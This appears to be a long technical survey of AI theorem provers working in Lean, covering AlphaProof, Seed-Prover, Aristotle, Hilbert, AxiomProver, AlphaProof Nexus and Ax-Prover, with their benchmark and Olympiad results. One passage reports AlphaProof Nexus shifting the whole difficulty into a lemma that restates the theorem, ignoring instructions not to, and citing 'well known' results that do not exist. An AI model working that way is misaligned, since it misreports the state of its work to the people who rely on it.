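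If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem it is trying to solve. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini, working from 791 examples, writes variants of the problem in Lean, including special cases, generalizations, and possible lemmas and proof steps. Another program makes systematic changes to the hypotheses and the goal. Promising variants become the basis for more variants, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. The variants only have to be valid Lean, and many may be false.

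A copy of the trained network then trains only on these variants and the original problem, using the usual loop of proving and disproving. It stops once it proves the original.

Problem 1 of the 2024 Olympiad shows why easier variants might help. It asks for every real number α such that the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. A simple variant would assume that α is itself a whole number. Nothing then needs rounding, and the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. If α is even, this is always a multiple of n. If α is odd, the claim fails at n = 2, where the sum is 3α, an odd number. Someone who has solved this case already suspects the full answer, the even whole numbers, and only has to deal with values of α that are not whole.

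### Benchmark results in 2025

The published results cover three sets of problems. The first is a corrected version of miniF2F, without the false statements and contradictory hypotheses the team found in it. The second, formal-imo, contains 258 past Olympiad problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. The third contains 189 PutnamBench problems that the team kept out of training.

| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench subset |
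|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In November 2025, AlphaProof's scores were far higher than those of the other provers in the comparison. The best of these, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 5.3% of the same PutnamBench problems. Aleph's full score on PutnamBench has since surpassed AlphaProof's.

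At the last row's 500 TPU-days per problem, the formal-imo test alone used about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training. The extra computing helped some subjects more than others. Computing per problem grew 360,000-fold between the first row and the last. Over that range, in the supplement's breakdown by subject, the number theory score on formal-imo rose from 38.6% to 75.7%, while the combinatorics score rose only from 11.2% to 20.3%.

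Two things could have distorted the scores. The web text used in the network's early training may have included discussions of old Olympiad problems in ordinary language, although the team removed the Lean proofs and filtered similar problems out of the later training. The formal statements could also misstate the original problems. *The formal-imo benchmark*, Google's page for the released problem set, says that some statements came from Google and others from miniF2F and a Mathlib archive, and that online copies of the English problems often contradict each other. A new competition avoids the risk from training data because nobody has published solutions yet.

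### The 2024 Olympiad

The 2024 Olympiad took place in Bath, England, in July. Before seeing the problems, the DeepMind team stopped AlphaProof's main training and froze its settings. Lean experts then translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, the mathematicians who had agreed to grade the solutions, had told the team they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them. As a side experiment, the team also ran its automatic translator, which translated three of the five problems correctly.

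| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof, 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof, 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry2, 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof, 2–3 days |

Gowers and Myers gave all four solutions, including AlphaGeometry2's, full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, at the top of the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), 58 of the 609 contestants won gold, and only five solved Problem 6.

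Students had two sessions of four and a half hours, so a system that needed days would not have qualified for any medal. Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind’s latest*, also notes that the three problems AlphaProof itself solved were worth 21 points, in the bronze range.

The problems that AlphaProof solved all required it to find an answer before proving anything. Some readers thought the experts had supplied the answers, since the published Lean theorems contain them. In fact the experts left a blank. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team confirmed that Problem 1 had looked roughly like this:

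```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _ := by
  sorry
```

The expression in braces is the set of all α that meet the condition, and the underscore stands for the answer. Lean alone cannot check whether someone has filled the blank sensibly. Copying the left side into it would give a theorem that is trivially true but doesn't answer the question, so a person still has to recognize "the even whole numbers" as an answer.

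Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each such problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. The candidate answer "all whole numbers" fails for Problem 1, for example, because α = 1 and n = 2 give a sum of 3. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, so its practice at disproving statements helped in the competition as well as in training.

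Quick refutation eliminated only 7% of the candidate answers for Problem 6. That problem defines a class of functions f on the rational numbers and asks for the smallest c such that f(r) + f(−r) never takes more than c different values. The answer is 2. Ruling out 3 means proving that 2 is enough, which is a large part of the problem. Ruling out 1 requires finding a function in the class for which the expression takes two values. Quick refutation works well when a wrong answer has a simple counterexample, and most of the wrong answers here didn't have one.

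### Why combinatorics was harder

Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) suggested that AlphaProof may have failed on combinatorics because such problems are hard to translate into Lean. Problem 5, which asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters, was hard to translate. A Lean version has to define the snail's paths and a strategy that can change based on what earlier attempts revealed. The experts' first efforts failed, and they did not have a correct version within the first day.

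But AlphaProof worked from the experts' translations, so the difficulty of translating doesn't directly explain why it failed to find proofs. That difficulty may have affected its training, though. The automatic translator got only a third of its combinatorics test problems right, so AlphaProof probably had fewer realistic examples to practice on.

The proofs are also awkward to write in Lean. When someone on the forum asked why a computer couldn't just play through the games in such problems, Wieser replied that playing can suggest a strategy, but a proof has to cover everything an opponent might do. Nobody has separated these causes experimentally, but the low benchmark scores show that the two failures were not simply bad luck.

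### What mathematicians made of the proofs

Gowers called one of AlphaProof's constructions non-obvious and said the result was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. Scientific American also reported that he thought students would have scored higher with as much time as AlphaProof had, though he expected its solving times to come down.

The proofs surprised people who work with Lean professionally. On the forum, the mathematician Floris van Doorn called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing." The proof for Problem 2 begins with induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, and carries out the entire argument in the base case, leaving only a trivial induction step. Elsewhere, −a is wrapped in brackets and symbols that have no effect. The training penalizes extra tactics but does not reward clarity. DeepMind's Lean experts had to add comments to make the published proofs readable.

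The ugliness of the proofs limits what people can learn from them, but doesn't make them less reliable. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, worried that future AI systems and human mathematicians might not understand each other, but still thought such a system would be useful in research. Mathematicians often want to know whether a small, plausible lemma is true before building on it, and reliable confirmation is useful even if nobody reads the proof.

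Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, was more doubtful. He thought Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques. In his own field, Lean did not yet have the definitions needed even to state the interesting conjectures. Clara Grima, a mathematician quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), drew nearly the opposite conclusion. She argued that Olympiad problems require little background and a lot of ingenuity, and that acquiring background should be the easier part for a machine.

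### Limits and later systems

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that most academic groups could not afford AlphaProof's training, and that several days per problem is too slow. Their other main concern, which is close to Buzzard's, is that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts while research keeps adding new ones. They had not shown that test-time training would work in research. The same concern applies to physics, where Lean's library is much smaller. A researcher may have to define the system before stating anything about it, and AlphaProof's training gave it practice at proving statements rather than choosing definitions.

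Some of the caution expressed in 2025 is now out of date. Ramón López de Mántaras, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, saw no sign that such systems would extend to advanced research, even in the medium term. Six months later, DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, which, according to Aarhus University, settled long-standing open problems with computer-checked proofs.

Later progress did not always require expensive, specialized training like AlphaProof's. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that many of the later advances came from systems built on general-purpose language models with no special mathematical training.

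## Lean provers at the 2025 and 2026 Olympiads

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a year after AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 jointly earned a silver-medal score. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote solutions in ordinary language, which human judges marked. ByteDance and Harmonic built systems that write proofs in Lean. All four systems solved Problems 1 to 5, though ByteDance's finished one after the deadline, and none solved Problem 6.

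### Answers in words

DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think with extra training in mathematical reasoning. OpenAI used a general-purpose model without external aids, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* Both scored 35 points out of 42, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Gemini read the official problem texts and finished within the contestants' time limit, while AlphaProof had needed translated problems and several days.

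A system that never uses Lean can't mistranslate a problem into it, but a person has to check every line of the solution. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) argues that checking a complicated proof in words can be almost as hard as writing one. The judges also saw only the finished solutions. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped. A Lean proof doesn't show how it was produced either, but anyone can recheck it.

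### Seed-Prover's stock of lemmas

ByteDance's system keeps the parts of a failed attempt that worked, whereas earlier whole-proof provers discarded the attempt. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a language model trained to write several lemmas, or intermediate results, before the main theorem. Lean checks each lemma separately, so a failed attempt may still leave some proved lemmas. The system stores these in a pool for later attempts to use, along with their proofs and a record of which lemmas depend on which.

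Seed-Prover has three effort settings. In the light setting, it writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises, up to 16 times per attempt. This takes an hour or two. It solved one 2022 Olympiad problem that took 8,192 separate attempts without revision. The medium setting also runs this loop on each difficult lemma that the main proof leaves open, and the finished proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.

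In the heavy setting, Seed-Prover starts by generating about 5,000 conjectures about the problem instead of a plan. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, one conjecture might be that the function is periodic, or that it never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each conjecture and adds the proved ones to the pool, which holds thousands of facts after several days. The software then picks a few hundred of them for the attempt on the main theorem, favoring lemmas that Seed-Prover rarely managed to prove, because these often turn out to be crucial. This lets the system make progress on a problem that it could not solve in words.

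For the 2025 Olympiad, human experts wrote the Lean statements. When a problem asked for an unknown answer, another ByteDance model first suggested candidates. A separate geometry engine solved Problem 2 in two seconds. Problem 5 needed the medium setting, and Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed the heavy one. The proof of Problem 1 came after the July 18 deadline. The four problems Seed-Prover finished on time were worth 28 points, and a gold medal took 35, although the Harmonic team credit it with a gold-medal score.

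Seed-Prover also did well on a test closer to research, solving 81.8% of a set of problems from Lean projects, some in high-energy physics. Proofs in this set have to use definitions that the projects introduced. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model of the time, solved 44.3%. Seed-Prover was still weak at combinatorics, as AlphaProof had been, and proved only 30 of 100 problems in a combinatorics benchmark.

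### Aristotle's informal plan

In Harmonic's system, Aristotle, a language model writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas that should each have a very short proof, and translates the statements of those lemmas into Lean. If Lean reports errors in the statements, the model corrects them. A search similar to AlphaProof's then tries to prove the lemmas and the theorem one tactic at a time. If the theorem is still unproved, the model receives its list of lemmas with the proved ones marked. It keeps those and proposes new ones, either because the strategy was wrong or because the steps were too large.

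The informal proof can contain mistakes and still be useful. Problem 4 in 2025 was about infinite sequences of positive whole numbers. One of Aristotle's informal proofs included the claim that a sequence "becomes strictly decreasing" and must therefore end up constant, but a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant. Aristotle had mixed up sequences that fall at every step with sequences that never rise and sequences that fall only once. Lean would have rejected this argument, but Aristotle kept the main idea and corrected the mistake while writing the formal proof.

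Harmonic's staff translated the Olympiad problems by hand, but Aristotle wrote all the lemmas. A badly translated lemma can waste time, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks the complete proof against the statement that a person wrote. The same is true of definitions that appear only inside a proof. For Problem 3, which concerns a function f on the positive whole numbers, Aristotle defined the set of primes p with f(p) > 1. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has to understand the definitions used in its statement, but can ignore this set because it doesn't appear there.

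Aristotle's search used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, while AlphaProof's model had 3 billion. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle trained further during the competition, but on its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas instead of on generated variants of the problem.

### Hilbert's division of labor

Seed-Prover and Aristotle both depended on large models trained for formal proof. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines existing models instead. The paper cites an estimate that general reasoning models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language, while the best publicly available specialised prover solved 13% in Lean. General models planned proofs well but made many mistakes in long Lean files. Specialised provers wrote good short proofs but were bad at using existing theorems and correcting errors. Hilbert therefore uses a general model,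 Gemini 2.5 Pro, to plan the proof and a specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, to prove the individual steps.

The specialised prover first tries the whole theorem four times. If it fails, Gemini looks up relevant theorems in Mathlib, writes an informal proof and turns it into an outline in Lean. For the claim that n² + n is always even, which is far too easy to need this treatment, the outline might be:

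```lean
theorem target (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h1 : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  rw [h1]
  exact h2
```

The outline compiles, and its last two lines derive the theorem from `h1` and `h2`, which confirms that the outline works before Hilbert has proved either step. Hilbert then turns each step into a separate theorem, and the specialised prover makes four attempts at each.

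If a step remains unproved, Gemini checks whether it is true as written. A step can be false because the outline left out a condition, or because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so that 2 − 5 is 0. If the step is faulty, Hilbert goes back to the outline. If it looks correct, Gemini tries to write a short proof itself. If that fails too, Hilbert breaks the step into smaller ones in the same way, up to five levels deep.

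Goedel-Prover-V2 alone solved about 75% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F with four attempts each, while Gemini alone had solved 49.1% even with 16,384 attempts. Together in Hilbert, they solved 99.2% of these problems and 462 of the 660 in PutnamBench. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker general model, gpt-oss-120b, the PutnamBench score fell to 88 problems. This was about the same as the specialised prover's own best result, so on hard problems the prover was of little use without a strong general model to direct it.

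### PutnamBench fills up

Aleph, the agent from Logical Intelligence, overtook Hilbert within months. The benchmark grew slightly over the same period, so the totals differ.

| Date | System | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 |
| December 22, 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 |
| January 6, 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 |
| August 25, 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 |

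According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph averaged about six hours and $74 per problem in the August run, and the most expensive problem cost $1,469.

General models were improving at the same time. In December 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reported 213 PutnamBench proofs from such models with simple instructions, enough for third place on the leaderboard. By October 29, 2026, four models had solved every problem in Vals AI's *ProofBench*, among them Claude Sonnet 5.5, which averaged six minutes and 56 cents per problem. Epoch AI describes the problems as advanced undergraduate or graduate level, with expert-vetted Lean statements. The models can search Mathlib and run code, but they don't hand the Lean work to a specialised prover, so Hilbert's division of labor, which made sense for the models of 2025, is no longer necessary at this level.

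Lean's own leaderboard uses harder problems. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, is in first place there with 264 solved.

### Full marks in 2026

AxiomProver is a group of agents that work together on Lean proofs. In December 2025 it attempted that year's Putnam, the competition that PutnamBench's problems come from. A proctor sent Axiom Math each half of the exam as that half began. AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems within the exam time and the other four over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives figures for each proof. One took 165 minutes and has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems.

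AxiomProver scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 Olympiad problems, according to Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Das gave the problems to four leading systems, AxiomProver and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and announced on LinkedIn that all four had full marks. *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, relays the result without giving solving times or naming whoever wrote or checked the Lean statements.

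Researchers give AxiomProver a problem in words, and it usually translates the problem into Lean itself before looking for a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Human experts did the translation for AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and Aristotle. Automatic translation saves days of expert work, but the Lean statement may not match the original problem. The evidence for AxiomProver's score is therefore weaker than the evidence for AlphaProof's three solutions in 2024, where the statements were public and two mathematicians graded the proofs.

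Two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, also announced perfect scores. RedNote said that the Olympiad's organizers had received its model's answers for marking and that the rules forbade human help. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

### Problems without a known answer

The Olympiad's organizers know the answers to their problems, so a mistranslated statement is easier to notice. An unexpected proof of an open problem may be a discovery or a sign that the formal statement is wrong.

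Many of the attempts so far concern questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom has collected more than 1,200 of them on a website. In January 2026, Aristotle produced a Lean proof for number 728, working from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first of Erdős's that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. But the wording on the website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant, so people first had to settle on an interpretation.

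Google DeepMind tried a much larger number with AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Its basic version is a simple agent in which Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, reads the compiler's messages, and leaves notes for its next session if gaps remain. In the full version, many such agents share a collection of unfinished proofs and can send individual steps to AlphaProof. Lean can't rank unfinished proofs by how promising they are, so a cheaper Gemini model does.

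The team ran the full version on all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements in Formal Conjectures, a public collection that DeepMind maintains. It solved nine (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures. The nine results belong to seven numbered problems, since two problems have two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the listed question. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original.

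Number 125 can be explained with school arithmetic. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest number in A below 243 is 121, and the largest in B below 256 is 85, so no sum lies strictly between 206 and 243. Powers of 3 and 4 repeatedly come close to each other, and AlphaProof Nexus used the resulting gaps to prove that the share keeps falling towards zero.

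The first Lean version of this problem did not match the intended one. The website used the word "density", which the Lean statement formalized as natural density. Natural density exists only if the share of numbers up to N settles on a single value as N grows, so showing that the share never settles would be enough to answer no. After AlphaProof Nexus proved this version, the website's wording changed to lower density, the smallest value that the share keeps returning to. AlphaProof Nexus then also solved the corrected problem. The same thing happened with the first part of problem 741, where the intended meaning was upper density.

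A third mismatch came from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. AlphaProof Nexus settled a question about real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that the counterexample was correct. In all three cases the proofs were valid, and people found the mismatch by asking what the question was supposed to mean.

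In its unfinished proofs, AlphaProof Nexus often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left a `sorry` there. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also left gaps for results that it described as well known but that did not exist. A proof in ordinary language could hide either problem, but in Lean the `sorry` shows that the proof is incomplete.

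DeepMind also tested AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini translated these into Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of the sequence. This check catches many wrong definitions but not all, because two different sequences can begin with the same terms. Reviewers confirmed that 44 of the proofs, covering 9% of the conjectures, were correctly stated and new.

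The elaborate design mattered less than the team had expected. When they later ran the basic agent on the nine solved Erdős problems, it solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine. A few months later, *OEIS Open* (2026) reported that a simple agent with newer models had resolved 147 of the same 492 conjectures at $50 each. At $200 per conjecture, the best models resolved about 44% of a random sample.

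Success rates like these depend heavily on which problems people choose and how they count them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 open conjectures in Lean, includes the question of how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the set counts each possibility as a separate conjecture, so a proof of any one would settle all three. An open problem may also be obscure rather than difficult, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, and some problems are labeled "open" only because nobody has noticed an old solution.

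With the physicist Mario Krenn, the DeepMind team also used AlphaProof Nexus to study which entangled states of several photons an experiment could produce with ordinary optical equipment. In these states, every photon gives the same result when measured, and there can be more than two possible results. Krenn's earlier work had turned the question into one about graphs, with a vertex for each photon and a color for each possible result. AlphaProof Nexus resolved several of the graph conjectures, including cases with 4, 6 and 10 photons. Lean checked the claims about graphs, while the link between a graph and an optical experiment rests on the physicists' argument.

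## Ax-Prover, a general language model with Lean tools

Hilbert used a general model to plan proofs and a specialised prover to write the individual steps. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2025) describes a system without a specialised prover. The team gave the general model Claude the tools that people use to write Lean, and let it work on a proof until the file compiled. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Axiomatic AI, tested the system on quantum theory as well as mathematics.

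Breen and colleagues object that specialised provers go out of date. Mathlib changes constantly, but a trained model reflects the version it learned from. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released on April 30, 2025, used a lemma about square roots that Mathlib had marked as obsolete on March 3. They also argue that specialised training leaves a model unable to use tools or discuss a proof with a researcher. A general model can do both and has some knowledge of physics, but it makes many mistakes in Lean. Ax-Prover lets the model find and correct those mistakes.

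### Roles and tools

Ax-Prover consists of three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Orchestrator hands the theorem to the Prover, passes on error reports and decides when to stop. The Prover writes the proof. The Verifier compiles the file and reports errors, but never edits anything. The Prover also compiles its own work, but it sometimes stops while errors remain or runs out of steps, so Breen and colleagues added the Verifier as a separate check.

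The Prover first finds a `sorry` in a Lean file. It sketches the argument in words and turns each step into a Lean statement that starts with `have` and ends with `sorry`. Then it works through the steps in order, replacing each `sorry` with tactics and compiling the file before moving on. Hilbert's outlines have the same form, but in Ax-Prover one model both writes the outline and fills the gaps.

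The Lean tools come from lean-lsp-mcp, an open-source project by Oliver Dressler. On 100 hard competition problems, the Prover made about 101 tool calls per problem. These are the five tools it used most.

| Tool | What it does | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| `edit_file` | Changes the proof file | 36.8 |
| `lean_diagnostic_messages` | Compiles the file and returns errors and warnings | 30.7 |
| `lean_goal` | Shows what remains to be proved at a given line | 8.2 |
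| `lean_loogle` | Searches the newest Mathlib by the form of a statement | 5.9 |
| `lean_leansearch` | Searches a slightly older Mathlib for relevant theorems | 4.3 |

Two thirds of the calls were edits and compilations, so the Prover spent most of its effort trying something and reading Lean's reply.

The Verifier accepts a file if it has no errors and contains neither `sorry` nor its equivalent, `admit`. This rule alone would let through a proof that relied on an added axiom. For the benchmark results, the team also used lean4checker, which rechecks compiled proofs with Lean's kernel.

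### The diagonal of a quantum observable

In quantum mechanics, a Hermitian matrix represents an observable, which is a measurable quantity such as energy or spin. A matrix is Hermitian if it equals its conjugate transpose, the matrix formed by swapping its rows with its columns and replacing every entry x + iy with x − iy. A diagonal entry stays in place when the rows and columns swap, so in a Hermitian matrix it must equal its own conjugate. If x + iy = x − iy, then y = 0, so the entry is real.

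One of the team's test problems asks for a proof of this in Lean. The problem defines an `Observable` as a structure with two fields, a matrix and a proof that the matrix is Hermitian. Ax-Prover's proof has five steps. With the gaps still open, its outline would look roughly like this:

```lean
theorem diagonal_real {n : ℕ} (A : Observable n) (i : Fin n) :
    (A.matrix i i).im = 0 := by
  have h1 : A.matrix.conjTranspose = A.matrix := by sorry
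  have h2 : A.matrix.conjTranspose i i = A.matrix i i := by sorry
  have h3 : A.matrix.conjTranspose i i = star (A.matrix i i) := by sorry
  have h4 : star (A.matrix i i) = A.matrix i i := by sorry
  sorry
```

Here `.im` is the imaginary part and `star` means complex conjugation. The Hermitian field of the structure proves `h1`, and rewriting with `h1` proves `h2`. A Mathlib lemma that states the definition of the conjugate transpose proves `h3`. Combining `h2` and `h3` gives `h4`. Another Mathlib lemma then finishes the proof, because a complex number equals its conjugate exactly when its imaginary part is zero.

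Claude Sonnet 4, the model inside Ax-Prover, failed on this problem without tools. It came close, deriving the fact in `h4`, but then told Lean to expand a conjugate transpose that was no longer in the expression, so Lean rejected the proof. Deleting that command would not have been enough, because the last line shows only that the imaginary part y equals −y, while the theorem needs y = 0. Both mistakes are easy to fix with Lean's error messages, but Sonnet had only one attempt and never received them.

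DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also started from the Hermitian property and took its diagonal entry. After some simplification it called `aesop`, a general search tactic, which failed with a message that it had made no progress. Breen and colleagues blame a type mismatch at the start, where the proof used the type `IsHermitian` in place of an equation. That explanation is doubtful because `IsHermitian` is Mathlib's name for that equation, and Ax-Prover's step `h1` uses the same property as an equation without trouble. The error message also comes from the last tactic, not from the step they blame.

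The mathematics takes two lines, so the mistakes were in the use of Lean. The theorem is about Hermitian matrices. The definition of `Observable` assumes the quantum mechanical postulate that such matrices represent measurable quantities.

### Two new sets of problems

Breen and colleagues built two datasets for their tests because the existing ones consisted mostly of competition problems.

AbstractAlgebra has 100 exercises from the textbook *Abstract Algebra* by Dummit and Foote. Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked out the mathematical statements from the scanned text, and an agent using the same model translated them into Lean. The agent received a file of definitions for each section of the book and was not allowed to invent new ones. It wrote three versions of each statement and revised each version up to three times using the compiler's messages. One exercise is to prove that every reflection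 in the symmetry group of a regular polygon has order 2, meaning that reflecting twice changes nothing.

QuantumTheorems has 134 theorems that people selected from Nielsen and Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*. Claude Opus wrote the formal statements and attempted the proofs. A quantum physicist then reviewed both, corrected mistakes and standardized the definitions. Finally, the team replaced the proofs with `sorry`. The easy problems need proofs of 1 to 10 lines, and the intermediate ones need 10 to 50.

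Even after expert review, a Lean statement can differ from the physics it is meant to describe. One theorem in the set is about a measurement described by a projector P, a Hermitian matrix with P² = P. According to the theorem, the state after the measurement is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1, so applying P again leaves it unchanged. The proof is that if ψ is the state before the measurement, then P(Pψ) = P²ψ = Pψ, and Pψ is not zero because the outcome has a nonzero probability by assumption.

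The Lean statement takes Pψ as the state after the measurement, but in physics the state is Pψ divided by its length. For example, if P keeps only the first coordinate and ψ is (0.6, 0.8), then Pψ is (0.6, 0), while the state after the measurement is (1, 0). The problem defines a quantum state as having length 1, so (0.6, 0) isn't one. Lean doesn't check the physical claim itself, but the claim follows from the checked theorem in one easy step, because dividing an eigenvector by its length gives another eigenvector.

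### Results

The table compares the percentages of problems solved by Ax-Prover (running Claude Sonnet 4), DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover, and Sonnet 4 on its own.

| Problems | Ax-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Kimina-Prover | Sonnet 4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbstractAlgebra, easy | 72 | 26 | 12 | 10 |
| AbstractAlgebra, intermediate | 56 | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| **AbstractAlgebra, all** | **64** | **24** | **13** | **8** |
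| QuantumTheorems, easy | 100 | 88 | 72 | 54 |
| QuantumTheorems, intermediate | 92 | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| **QuantumTheorems, all** | **96** | **61** | **57** | **40** |

The team also drew 300 problems from NuminaMath-LEAN, a large collection of competition problems. Ax-Prover solved 51% of these, including 26 of the 100 for which the collection had no proof. DeepSeek-Prover solved 28% and Sonnet 5%. Kimina-Prover scored 31%, but this means little because the team took a third of the problems from those Kimina-Prover had solved during training and the rest from those it had not.

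On PutnamBench, Ax-Prover used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, with up to 400 calls to the model per problem. It solved 92 of the 660 problems with one attempt at each. This was far behind Hilbert and Seed-Prover but slightly ahead of the best open-source specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, which had solved 86 with 184 attempts at each.

Running 1,000 problems cost about $4,000 with Ax-Prover, $2,000 with Kimina-Prover and $300 with DeepSeek-Prover. The specialised provers each needed a rented machine with eight data-center GPUs, and setting them up took expertise that most physics groups lack. Ax-Prover runs on a laptop, and its users pay for access to Claude.

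### Was the comparison fair?

All four systems had one attempt per problem. For the other three, that meant writing a single proof, while Ax-Prover could make up to 200 calls to the model over 25 minutes, compiling and revising as it went. Breen and colleagues defend the single attempt as realistic, since researchers can't afford to run a prover hundreds of times. But at the prices they give, the $4 that Ax-Prover spent on a problem would have paid for 13 attempts by DeepSeek-Prover.

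Results on FATE-M, another set of algebra problems, suggest how much extra attempts might have helped DeepSeek-Prover. Requena and colleagues list its score on that set as 25.3% with one attempt, close to its 24% on AbstractAlgebra, and 62.7% with 64 attempts. If extra attempts help as much on AbstractAlgebra, DeepSeek-Prover could nearly match Ax-Prover's 64%, but at about $19 per problem. Ax-Prover would still be cheaper, but its advantage would be much smaller than the scores of 64% and 24% suggest. On FATE-H, a harder set, 64 attempts raised DeepSeek-Prover's score only from 0.4% to 3%, so extra attempts mostly help with easier problems.

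The team made both new datasets with help from Claude, which could have favored a system that runs on Claude. Opus had tried to prove the quantum theorems while the team was making that set. But Sonnet 4 is also a Claude model, and on its own it scored below both specialised provers, so familiarity with the problems can't explain much of Ax-Prover's lead. The comparison with Sonnet alone shows that the tools and repeated revision matter a great deal, but not which matters more, because Sonnet had neither.

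Breen and colleagues attribute Ax-Prover's lead in quantum theory to the narrow training of specialised provers, but the scores only partly support this. DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina-Prover did far better on QuantumTheorems than on AbstractAlgebra, and DeepSeek-Prover solved 88% of the easy quantum problems. The quantum set is mostly short exercises in linear algebra, and their length may matter more than their physical subject. On the longer problems, DeepSeek-Prover's score fell to 48% while Ax-Prover's stayed at 92%.

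The published quantum totals also don't add up. Each total should be an average of the easy and intermediate scores, weighted by how many problems of each kind the set contains. If e is the share of easy problems, DeepSeek-Prover's row requires

88e + 48(1 − e) = 61

so e is about 33%. The same calculation gives 50% for Ax-Prover and 61% for both Kimina-Prover and Sonnet. All four worked on the same problems, so e should be the same each time. Rounding explains most of the difference between 50% and 61%, but it can't explain 33%, so at least one of DeepSeek-Prover's figures must be wrong. If its separate scores are right and between 50% and 61% of the problems are easy, its total should be between 68% and 72%. Ax-Prover's lead would then shrink from 35 points to about 25.

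### A theorem that was false

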